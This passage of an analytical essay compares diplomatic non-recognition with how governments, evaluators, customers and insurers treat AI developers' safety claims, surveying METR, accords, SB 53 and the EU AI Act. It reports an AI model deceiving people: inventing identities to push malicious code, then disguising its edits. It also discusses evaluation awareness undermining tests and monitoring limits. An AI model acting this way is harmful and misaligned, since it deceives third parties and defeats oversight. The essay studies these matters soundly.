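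METR got better terms than in its earlier reviews. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

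METR began the November assessment two months before this announcement, under looser terms that let Anthropic redact *any* non-public information, so it would be unfair to treat that assessment as proof that the October terms have failed. The first major report written entirely under the October terms will be a better test. The result will depend largely on how narrow the categories are, because a great deal of evidence about the pace of AI research could count as information about model design.

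### Gyges's objections

Four days after Amodei's proposal became public, SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) and flatly answered no. Gyges objected to METR's social ties, size, funding and lack of authority.

METR has disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm would have to keep people with such connections off an audit. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the field of AI safety is small, and many of the people who understand these systems well enough to find mistakes have worked or studied with people at the companies. A stricter rule could still be worth having, even if reviews took longer or needed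 people from other fields.

Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees for METR, against thousands at Anthropic. Two and a half people spent eleven weeks on the November assessment, which covered a single subject. A team of that size can examine a few questions well but cannot watch everything a large company does. Anthropic's use of several evaluators might help if they share what they find.

METR refuses money from AI companies for its work but accepts free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of those models. METR states on its website that it uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. For the November assessment it used the tokens mostly to analyse data. Gyges points out that tokens are worth cash and that METR's could amount to millions of dollars. METR could hardly test a company's models without using them, so some free access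 is unavoidable. Dependence is the more serious concern. In its own announcement, Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent and rules out financial ties such as equity, but an evaluator that needs a company's tokens, laptops and goodwill to do its work risks losing them if it offends the company.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, funded the research centre from which METR split off. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and co-wrote with three others the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025. METR appears to have mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, Gyges writes, but it later received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that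 the donors always intended the money for METR but admits to being unable to prove it. None of this shows that anyone influenced a review, but an auditor in another industry would have to disclose or avoid such connections.

Gyges's strongest objection is about authority, though the essay treats it as the least important. A bank cannot remove its government supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR also cannot order the company to delay a model or fix a safeguard. Amodei was right that evaluators learn more from inside an institution, but his comparison with banking is misleading about the most important feature of bank supervision. Gyges calls the comparison a malicious lie, but the essay offers no good evidence for that.

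METR does not seem to be trying to please Anthropic. It found the miscounted survey answer, called one of the company's main arguments far from adequate, and reported that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold the company said they had not reached. But METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings, which are what most people will remember, and a company can accept criticism of the details more easily than a finding that its models are too dangerous to use. METR has not yet had to publish such a finding about Anthropic, so nobody knows how either organisation would behave if it did.

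Publishing more evidence would help with this problem too. Cotra argues that when evaluators explain what they saw and how they analysed it, outside scientists can tell a competent and tough evaluator from one that is too friendly. Gyges's doubts about METR would matter less if other experts could repeat METR's reasoning. For the November assessment they mostly can't, because Anthropic removed the evidence they would need.

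## Who can refuse an AI developer's safety claim

METR could say publicly that Anthropic's argument was far from adequate, but it had no power to delay a model. In 1980 the Security Council could at least oblige governments to treat Israel's law on Jerusalem as void. The European Commission has the clearest comparable power over an AI developer's safety claim, but it has been able to enforce its rules only since August 2026 and only in the European market. Under the other main arrangements of 2026, the developer mostly decides whether its own claim is good enough.

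| Arrangement | Who receives the claim | What the developer must show | Can an outsider stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | A committee of the company's own board | Reports from its internal teams and an outside auditor | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | The public and, "where appropriate", outside evaluators | Capabilities, limitations and known risks | No |
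| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The public and a state emergency office | A safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | No, but the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | The European Commission | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports, plus access to the model on demand | Yes, in the EU |

### The White House accord

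On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here simply means AI, which Trump prefers to call by that name. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have

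- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and afterwards;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether somebody has fixed any faults;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and sees that the company fixes the faults.

Trump called the accord morally binding. It has no penalty and no enforcer, and it creates no new regulatory requirements.

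Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. There is a practical case for self-policing, because the people who know how to monitor an advanced model mostly work for the companies, and nobody has settled what a good audit involves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. Self-policing had also produced some candour, since three of the signatories had recently disclosed embarrassing incidents in which their models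 reached beyond a test environment.

The same incidents are also the main evidence against relying on it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people at OpenAI saw the danger, but nobody there could overrule the executives. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic a few weeks before the accord and wrote that neither company was "acting with responsibility". Even Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

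The accord relies on the board committee to check an executive who ignores warnings. Directors can stop a release, but they also answer for the company's commercial success, and using their authority can go badly, as it did for the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. An outside auditor who assesses only whether a company's controls work might approve a monitoring system that works as designed, even if the model is dangerous in a way the designers never considered.

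A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission has long taken action against companies that broke their published privacy policies, arguing that they had deceived consumers, and it could try the same argument about safety. But a regulator would have to show exactly what the company had promised, and the accord is short and general.

### Paris and the United Nations

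Six weeks later, President Macron of France persuaded a different group to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. Some governments may have joined late, but that would not explain why the Japanese company Sakana AI is only on Stanciuc's list. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

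The Paris signatories promise more openness than those in Washington. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to being able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so outsiders can compare them.

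The promise of outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support it only where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could cite any of those conditions to keep an evaluator out. On other points, such as real-time monitoring of new abilities, developers merely "recognize the importance" of acting. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement. It also sets no common limit on risk.

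The signatories do commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That could become a serious obligation in a country with demanding standards, but it adds little where a government has none.

Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. For now, nobody at the UN receives developers' claims. Its scientific panel on AI summarises research and cannot inspect companies. The United States and China, neither of which signed in Paris, could each veto a binding decision by the Security Council.

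### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

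The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so it can be used to challenge only dishonest or careless safety claims. The exemption might well cover Anthropic's eleven-month overestimate of its weapons classifier, for example. The attorney general cannot use SB 53 to keep a model off the market. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

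The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market.

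The Commission can check a developer's report by demanding documents, examining the model itself and appointing independent experts to help. If it finds a serious risk, it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even though "request" sounds as mild as the Security Council's "calls upon". For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

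These powers have two main gaps. A developer does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so Europeans may already be using the model when officials begin to doubt the developer's claims about it. The rules also mainly concern models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that only the developer's own staff use. California's rules cover internal use better, though the state can do less with what it learns.

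### What Washington would need to prove

The US federal government has no comparable power to license AI models. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and stressed in its fact sheet that the order did not amount to mandatory licensing or clearance, according to *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), a Blaze Media opinion piece.

Anthropic drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. On 16 October Politico published the confidential draft, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.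 Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The standard matters because it determines who has to prove what. A drug company must show a regulator that its product is safe enough before selling it, so inconclusive evidence keeps the drug off the market. Under Anthropic's draft, a model could still be sold if the evidence were inconclusive. METR's October objections to Anthropic's case would not have met the standard, because finding that nobody has shown a model to be safe does not show that catastrophe is imminent. The government would also need evidence that is mostly held by the company. A power to block models could be abused, and a court hearing protects developers from officials who want to punish them for political reasons. But a judge could also provide that protection under a lower standard, such as a substantial risk that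 the developer has failed to address.

The government can also use other laws. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) mentions that the Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models, in the summer of 2026. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could bypass the models' guardrails. The administration later restored access. The ban was a refusal with immediate effect, based on doubts about a developer's safeguards, and it apparently needed no new AI law. But an export ban does little for Americans if the safeguards are weak, and foreign customers can lose a model without any say in the decision.

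### What the UK's testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science ministry, tests advanced models but cannot order a developer to do anything. It mainly contributes evidence that the developer did not produce. In late July 2026 its staff were running a hacking exercise in which an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. They ran it 122 times with seven models. To find the limit of what the models could do, they gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

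AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that turned to real people and organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

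Nine runs out of 43 is about 21 percent, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Ordinary customers also do not get the model with its filters off. The incident does establish that a model could deceive real people in pursuit of a goal without being told to, because one clear case is enough to show this.

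AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately and published their findings on 23 October, Anthropic's as *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in a safe environment to test whether Mythos 5 could be excused because it thought the people were part of the simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

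Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. If the cause was evaluation awareness, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk report, the better behaviour is weak evidence of what the models would do at a customer's office.

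Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it behaves well because it suspects an evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues showed that models can give bad reasons for their actions, and warned that this could make monitoring harder. A better test would present the same temptation with stronger and weaker signs of an evaluation, and check whether the model's behaviour changed. Until somebody does this convincingly, the newer models' better scores are only modest evidence that they are safer.

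The institute had also made mistakes. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It planned to have METR review the incident. AISI (2026) later wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models in it behave as expected. This rule is sensible, but it may make tests easier for models to recognise, since real workplaces are rarely so well sealed.

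AISI also depends on developers for access to models. In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, which Jones describes as the first time the company had bypassed it. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the US government to expand access. Jones reports no connection with the July incident. The British government could not insist on a test, and an institute that tests only by invitation can lose access to the models it most needs to test.

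### OpenAI's safety cases and halt system

OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. In November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company supervises its own models. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

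These promises are more specific than those in either declaration, and an outsider could easily check the halt time. An auditor could choose running jobs at random, order each one to stop and record when the last output appeared. There is no public record of anyone outside OpenAI doing this or reviewing one of the new safety cases in full, so outsiders have only the company's word for most of these promises. The outside audit that OpenAI accepted in the White House accord would be a good occasion for the halt test, if the auditor published the results.

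Even a verified shutdown time of 35 seconds would not include the more important delay, which is the time before anyone orders the shutdown. In the British incident, staff shut everything down within an hour of the first alert, but that alert came on 28 July and the agents had begun acting against outsiders on the 25th. Somebody has to notice the problem and be willing to interrupt expensive work. Stopping a model's output also does not undo what it has already done, such as sending a file or creating an account on someone else's system. A good safety case would have to cover how problems are detected and who has the authority to order a halt, as well as how fast the switch works.

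### Customers, procurement offices and insurers

A customer can refuse a product without proving anything. In 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after employees put confidential source code into one. In March 2024 the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot assistant because it might send House data to unapproved cloud services. Eighteen months later the House began giving staff access to a version with stronger protections. The House's refusal worked because it had a specific objection and Microsoft wanted the business.

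Governments can do this on a larger scale. In February 2025, Australia ordered its agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices, citing an unacceptable security risk. All three refusals concerned data security. They show that large customers will act on their own assessment of a supplier, but none of them was judging a claim that a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is much harder for a purchasing department to evaluate.

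The Pentagon's refusal of Anthropic had little to do with whether the company's safety claims were true. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). As Taft reasoned about Costa Rica, a refusal is poor evidence about the facts when the refusing party had other motives.

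Insurers have a more direct interest in whether a risk is low, since they pay if it is not. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude liabilities from AI tools. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. An insurer may exclude these liabilities without thinking that a particular model is dangerous. Insurers can cope with many separate accidents, but a fault in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of firms at once, and there is little history from which to set a price. Developers whose customers want cover for AI liabilities may have to show insurers unpublished evidence.

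## What non-recognition implies for AI claims, and where the comparison fails

An insurer that excludes AI from its policies is declining to act on someone else's word, much as most governments do by keeping their embassies in Tel Aviv. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between diplomatic non-recognition and the treatment of AI developers' claims. The nearest work, *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023), considers how ChatGPT's answers might shape people's ideas about which territorial claims are legitimate. Critics have therefore not yet tested the argument below.

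*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), part of an older literature on checking what developers say, defined trust as confidence in another party's claims based on evidence about their accuracy, and asked how far AI developers could make verifiable claims. That work is mostly about getting evidence, while diplomats have more experience with what to do when two sides will not agree.

### The cases side by side

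| Claim | Was it true? | Did the claimed status follow? | What did others do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem, complete and united, is Israel's capital (1980) | Nobody doubted that the Knesset had passed the law | No, according to the Security Council | Thirteen embassies left; ten governments have one there now |
| Israeli law applies on the Golan Heights (1981) | Israel controlled the plateau | No, according to the Council | The United States accepted the claim in 2019; no other state had by the end of 2024 |
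| India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons (1998, 2006) | Largely, though the yields were probably smaller than announced | No, because they tested after the treaty's cutoff date | Prepared for real weapons, punished North Korea, later let India buy reactors |
| OpenAI has built AGI (contract of 2019) | OpenAI apparently never made the claim | OpenAI's board would have decided; from 2025 a panel would have checked | Microsoft bargained until payments no longer depended on it |
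| Claude found a flaw in HAWK and the origin of the NIST seeds (2026) | Yes | No status at stake | HAWK's designers withdrew it; a cryptographer reproduced the seeds |
| AI models found flaws in cryptography now in use (2026) | Very likely, on secret evidence | No status at stake | Governments and companies hurried to replace old codes |
| Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk | Probably | Unclear whether they were still below the company's early warning threshold | METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument |
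| OpenAI can halt a job's output within 35 seconds (2026) | Unverified | No status at stake | No outsider has reported a test |

Governments have had any success in refusing to recognize a status only when someone other than the claimant had written the rule before the claim was made. Israel could not amend the ban on acquiring land by war, and India could not move the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date. An AI developer usually writes the rule itself or negotiates it with one business partner. Anthropic had a good reason to reword its threshold for AI research in April, but a government cannot hold a company to a category that the company can redefine.

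Outsiders who want to reject safety claims therefore need their own rule first. The European Union has made a start with its computing threshold for systemic risk. The threshold is as arbitrary as the treaty's date, but both have the advantage of not being chosen by the claimant.

### Validity and truth

The Council judged whether Israel's law was valid without needing to investigate any facts, and its members could settle by vote how the United Nations would treat the law. A vote cannot make an AI model safe or dangerous, so it would make no sense for a government to declare a safety claim "null and void".

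*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. The paper adds that "Fragility is not falsehood", and a fragile claim may well be true and useful. Outsiders such as a hospital can sensibly decline to treat a fragile claim as sufficient grounds for using a model on patients, without calling it false. Approval for use on patients is a status, like a medical licence, and depends on what others accept, even though the risk to the patients does not.

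This reply works, but it means abandoning much of the analogy. The Council never had to say what evidence would change its position on Jerusalem, because no evidence would have. But someone who refuses a safety claim for lack of proof ought to say what proof would be enough, and accept the claim if that proof arrives.

The UN Security Council's small habit of putting quotation marks around "basic law" transfers well to AI, where titles also help persuade readers. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people in AI safety have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering to justify claims about AI that nobody can verify, and that soldiers and civilians will suffer if armed forces rely on those claims. The charge is too broad if it covers everyone who writes a safety case, since some safety cases contain real evidence. But a reader can call a safety case an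 argument about safety until someone outside the company has examined it.

### Refusing without a breach of law

States must refuse to recognise an annexation because the annexing state has committed a serious breach of international law. But a developer that publishes an unverified claim may have done nothing wrong, and may have been honest, careful and right.

The law also depends on everyone being able to see the breach. A state that helps another to commit an unlawful act is normally responsible only if it knew the circumstances. The International Law Commission left that requirement out of its ban on helping to maintain an illegal situation, explaining in its commentary that a state could hardly fail to notice a serious breach by another state. With AI, outsiders usually can't see a breach for themselves. They learned of the gap in Anthropic's weapons classifier only because the company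 disclosed it.

Refusal becomes a duty only when there has been a breach, but people often refuse things without a duty to do so. A bank can turn down a loan without accusing the applicant of fraud, and a drug company with an inconclusive trial cannot sell the drug even though it has broken no law. Outsiders may likewise ask an AI developer for proof without alleging wrongdoing. They should not copy the Security Council's censure unless the developer has misled somebody. In that case, the maxim that an unlawful act creates no rights fits quite well, because a company should not keep a permission it obtained by deception.

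Governments that are free to refuse recognition but have no duty to do so can change their minds one at a time, whenever a developer offers them something.

### Authority

The Council could bind the members of the United Nations, but METR, as Gyges objects, has no such power over Anthropic.

The Security Council's authority mattered less in 1980 than one might expect. States withdrew their embassies from Jerusalem although the Council's request was probably not binding, while Israel ignored a demand in much stronger language. The Council mainly helped by giving governments a common answer, so that none had to refuse recognition alone. Even a binding duty can be vague. In a dissertation on the duty of non-recognition, Moinet finds that states have an established habit of refusing to recognise unlawful situations but disagree about what the duty requires, and that their practice differs from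 what most scholars describe.

Some writers would create the missing authority. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses an arrangement in which developers would need an international body to approve their safety case before they built or deployed a system. Inspectors might review the code to confirm that the company followed its declared training process, and the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would stay in a few secure locations. The paper concedes that the safety case must still be good, since inspectors could faithfully enforce a bad one.

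Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI, to begin before the next major leap in capability. The process would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting the standards. The Assembly could not force a developer to comply, but it could help write the external rule that AI thresholds mostly lack.

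None of this fully answers the objection, because until somebody has the authority to stop a model, each party can withhold only what it controls. Britain's testers could not make Anthropic submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing. A shared standard would have strengthened their complaint, but it would not have given them access to the model.

### A refusal does not make a system safe

South Africa stayed in Namibia for nineteen years after the International Court of Justice told other states not to recognise its rule. A dangerous model would likewise remain on its developer's servers, and remain dangerous, even if every government rejected the developer's safety claim.

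The comparison fails most seriously when the harm is irreversible. At best, non-recognition has kept a legal claim alive until circumstances changed, as it did for the Baltic states. That helps only if the earlier situation can be restored, and nobody could restore it after an engineered epidemic or after a model had escaped its developer's control.

Refusing to use a model changes the facts a little, unlike refusing to recognise an annexation. A power company that keeps a model away from its control systems protects them from that model's mistakes, whatever others think of the developer's claim. Lost sales may also persuade the developer to produce better evidence.

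But the customer's refusal may not address the larger danger. In its August report, Anthropic argued that customers' use of its models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe compared with use inside the company, at least for the kinds of misalignment it already knew about or that appear only in some contexts. If that is right, most of that risk would remain even if every customer refused. Reducing it requires people with access to the company's own systems and the power to interrupt its work.

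### What carries over

An announcement does not settle whether a status applies, even when a company announces that it does *not*. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Based on METR's published assessment, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in that assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

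The threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must *plausibly* be due to AI automating that research. Under METR's estimates, the second condition is easy to meet and the first is a close call, so Cotra's reading is reasonable, though the public evidence does not require it.

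Diplomats mostly refuse to recognize a status that the claimant wants, such as sovereignty. An AI developer has reason to avoid being seen as having crossed a safety threshold, because crossing it brings obligations, so outsiders have to insist on the status instead of withholding it. Resolution 478 is a precedent for this. The Council called Israel "the occupying Power" in a city that Israel claimed as its capital, and affirmed that the Fourth Geneva Convention still applied there. Similarly, a government could treat a developer's threshold as crossed before the company says so, and expect the promised safeguards.

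Others can also withhold benefits that depend on a claim, as the European Union withholds its lower tariffs from settlement goods. In AI, the obvious benefits are contracts and insurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments buying AI from the most advanced developers require audits, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. It also recommends that they require these developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks.

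Practical dealings can continue in the meantime. In a case between Germany and Italy, the International Court of Justice held that granting a state immunity from foreign courts does not amount to recognising its conduct as lawful, because immunity only concerns which court may hear a case. Similarly, a ministry that uses a model to draft letters does not thereby accept the developer's claims about catastrophic risk, but it should say so, since developers tend to cite their large customers. The Court's exception for the people of Namibia also supports this approach, because ordinary users should not lose harmless services over a dispute about dangerous ones.

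When an important party makes an exception, others find it harder to keep refusing. Small states found it easier to put embassies in Jerusalem once the United States had done so, and Pakistan wanted the nuclear trade that India had obtained. Similarly, if a big government department takes a developer at its word, a smaller customer will find it harder to demand proof. The effect on developers may be worse. Brundage and colleagues warn that careful companies pay for real safety work while less careful ones can make similar claims for less, so a customer who does not check ends up favouring companies that spend less on safety. If a government must make an exception, it should at least get a public concession in return, as the nuclear suppliers did when India accepted inspections.

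### Claims of danger and claims of safety

AI companies announce both that their models can do alarming things and that their models are unlikely to cause harm. These claims need different evidence. One clear case is enough to show that a model can deceive people, as the British hacking exercise did. But good behaviour in a thousand tests cannot show that a model has no hidden aim because, as Seth and Sankarapu point out, a model that hides something during testing produces the same test results as one with nothing to hide.

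One study compared seven laws and policy documents from around the world with the access that outside testers normally get. Each document covered at least one kind of claim that testers could not check with that access. The gap between the access they needed and the access they could get was widest for claims that something is absent, such as deception or hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu propose giving testers access to models' internals. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, such probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. The researchers had access to the model's internals and to sets of examples for training and testing the probes, which outside verifiers usually lack. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that these methods are not yet mature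 enough to close the gap alone. A probe might still miss deception that differs from its training examples.

The consequences of a mistake differ too. Governments prepared for North Korea's bomb even though its first test had probably disappointed its designers, and organisations began replacing their cryptography without seeing the mathematics that threatened it. A state can, without contradiction, prepare for a danger nobody has proved and withhold permission from a system nobody has proved safe, because both decisions come from the same doubt.

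A developer's unproved warning can count even when its unproved reassurance is ignored, because a modest precaution against a false alarm usually wastes little. A developer might call this unfair, but it doesn't depend on companies being more honest about danger, and they may not be. Some precautions can do much more harm. Pakistan answered India's tests with tests of its own, and a government that raced to match every claimed breakthrough could create the danger it feared. An unproved warning justifies small steps or ones that are useful anyway, but a long ban on research needs better evidence.

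### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much a developer's word might be worth. Suppose that 80 percent of AI systems proposed for some sensitive use are safe enough for it. Developers of safe systems claim safety 95 percent of the time, and developers of unsafe ones do so 60 percent of the time, some dishonestly and others by mistake. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system is safe once its developer has said so:

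(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.76 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 86%

The claim raises the chance that the system is safe from 80 to 86 percent. It is only weak evidence because developers of unsafe systems often make the same claim.

Now suppose that accepting an unsafe system does 20 times as much harm as accepting a safe one does good. If *p* is the chance that the system is safe, accepting it is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than 20 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 20/21, or 95.2 percent. The developer's word is not enough to meet that threshold, but an audit might be, depending on how many unsafe systems it lets through. The table covers 1,000 proposed systems, of which 800 are safe, and counts the benefit of accepting one safe system as 1.

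| What the customer accepts | Safe systems accepted | Unsafe systems accepted | Chance that an accepted system is safe | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim of safety | 760 | 120 | 86.4% | −1,640 |
| A claim plus an audit that passes 90% of safe and 20% of unsafe systems | 684 | 24 | 96.6% | +204 |
| A claim plus an audit that passes 90% of safe and 50% of unsafe systems | 684 | 60 | 91.9% | −516 |

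The weaker audit is still informative, but a customer who relied on it would do worse than one who accepted nothing. An audit that passes 90 percent of safe systems would have to fail at least 72 percent of unsafe ones to reach 95.2 percent. That would be hard if some models behave well because they detect that they are being tested.

The calculation also assumes that the audit's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's. An auditor who relies on the company's own data may repeat its errors, which makes a pass weaker evidence. Brundage and colleagues address this with four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest can they rule out serious deception. The researchers put the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

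When the stakes are lower, and the harm from wrongful acceptance is only 5 times the benefit of rightful acceptance, the customer needs an 83.3 percent probability that the system is safe, and the developer's bare claim is enough. The same ministry can therefore let a model summarise its mail on the developer's word and keep it away from the power grid. Preparing for danger is also consistent with refusing permission, because there is still a 14 percent chance that the system is unsafe after the developer's claim. A precaution that means a certain loss of 1 but would prevent a loss of 20 is worth taking whenever that chance is above 5 percent.

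### Responses between yes and no

The choice is rarely between believing a developer and banning its model. In rough order of severity, an outsider can

- take no view, which is sensible for anyone who has no decision to make;
- ask for particular evidence by a particular date;
- pay for a test or an audit;
- accept the claim for some uses and refuse it for others;
- accept it for now, on conditions that end the acceptance if they fail;
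- withhold a contract, insurance cover or some other benefit;
- forbid the use, or order a recall, where the law allows it.

Acceptance that ends automatically should be used more often. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. The October verdict by Jurkovic and colleagues would have suited this approach, since it depended mainly on the limited abilities of the July models.

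Anyone who refuses to accept a developer's claim should also say which of these responses they have chosen. Governments that withheld recognition often failed to do this. A developer told only "we do not accept this" cannot tell whether to send more data or look for another customer.

### Delay, secrets and silence

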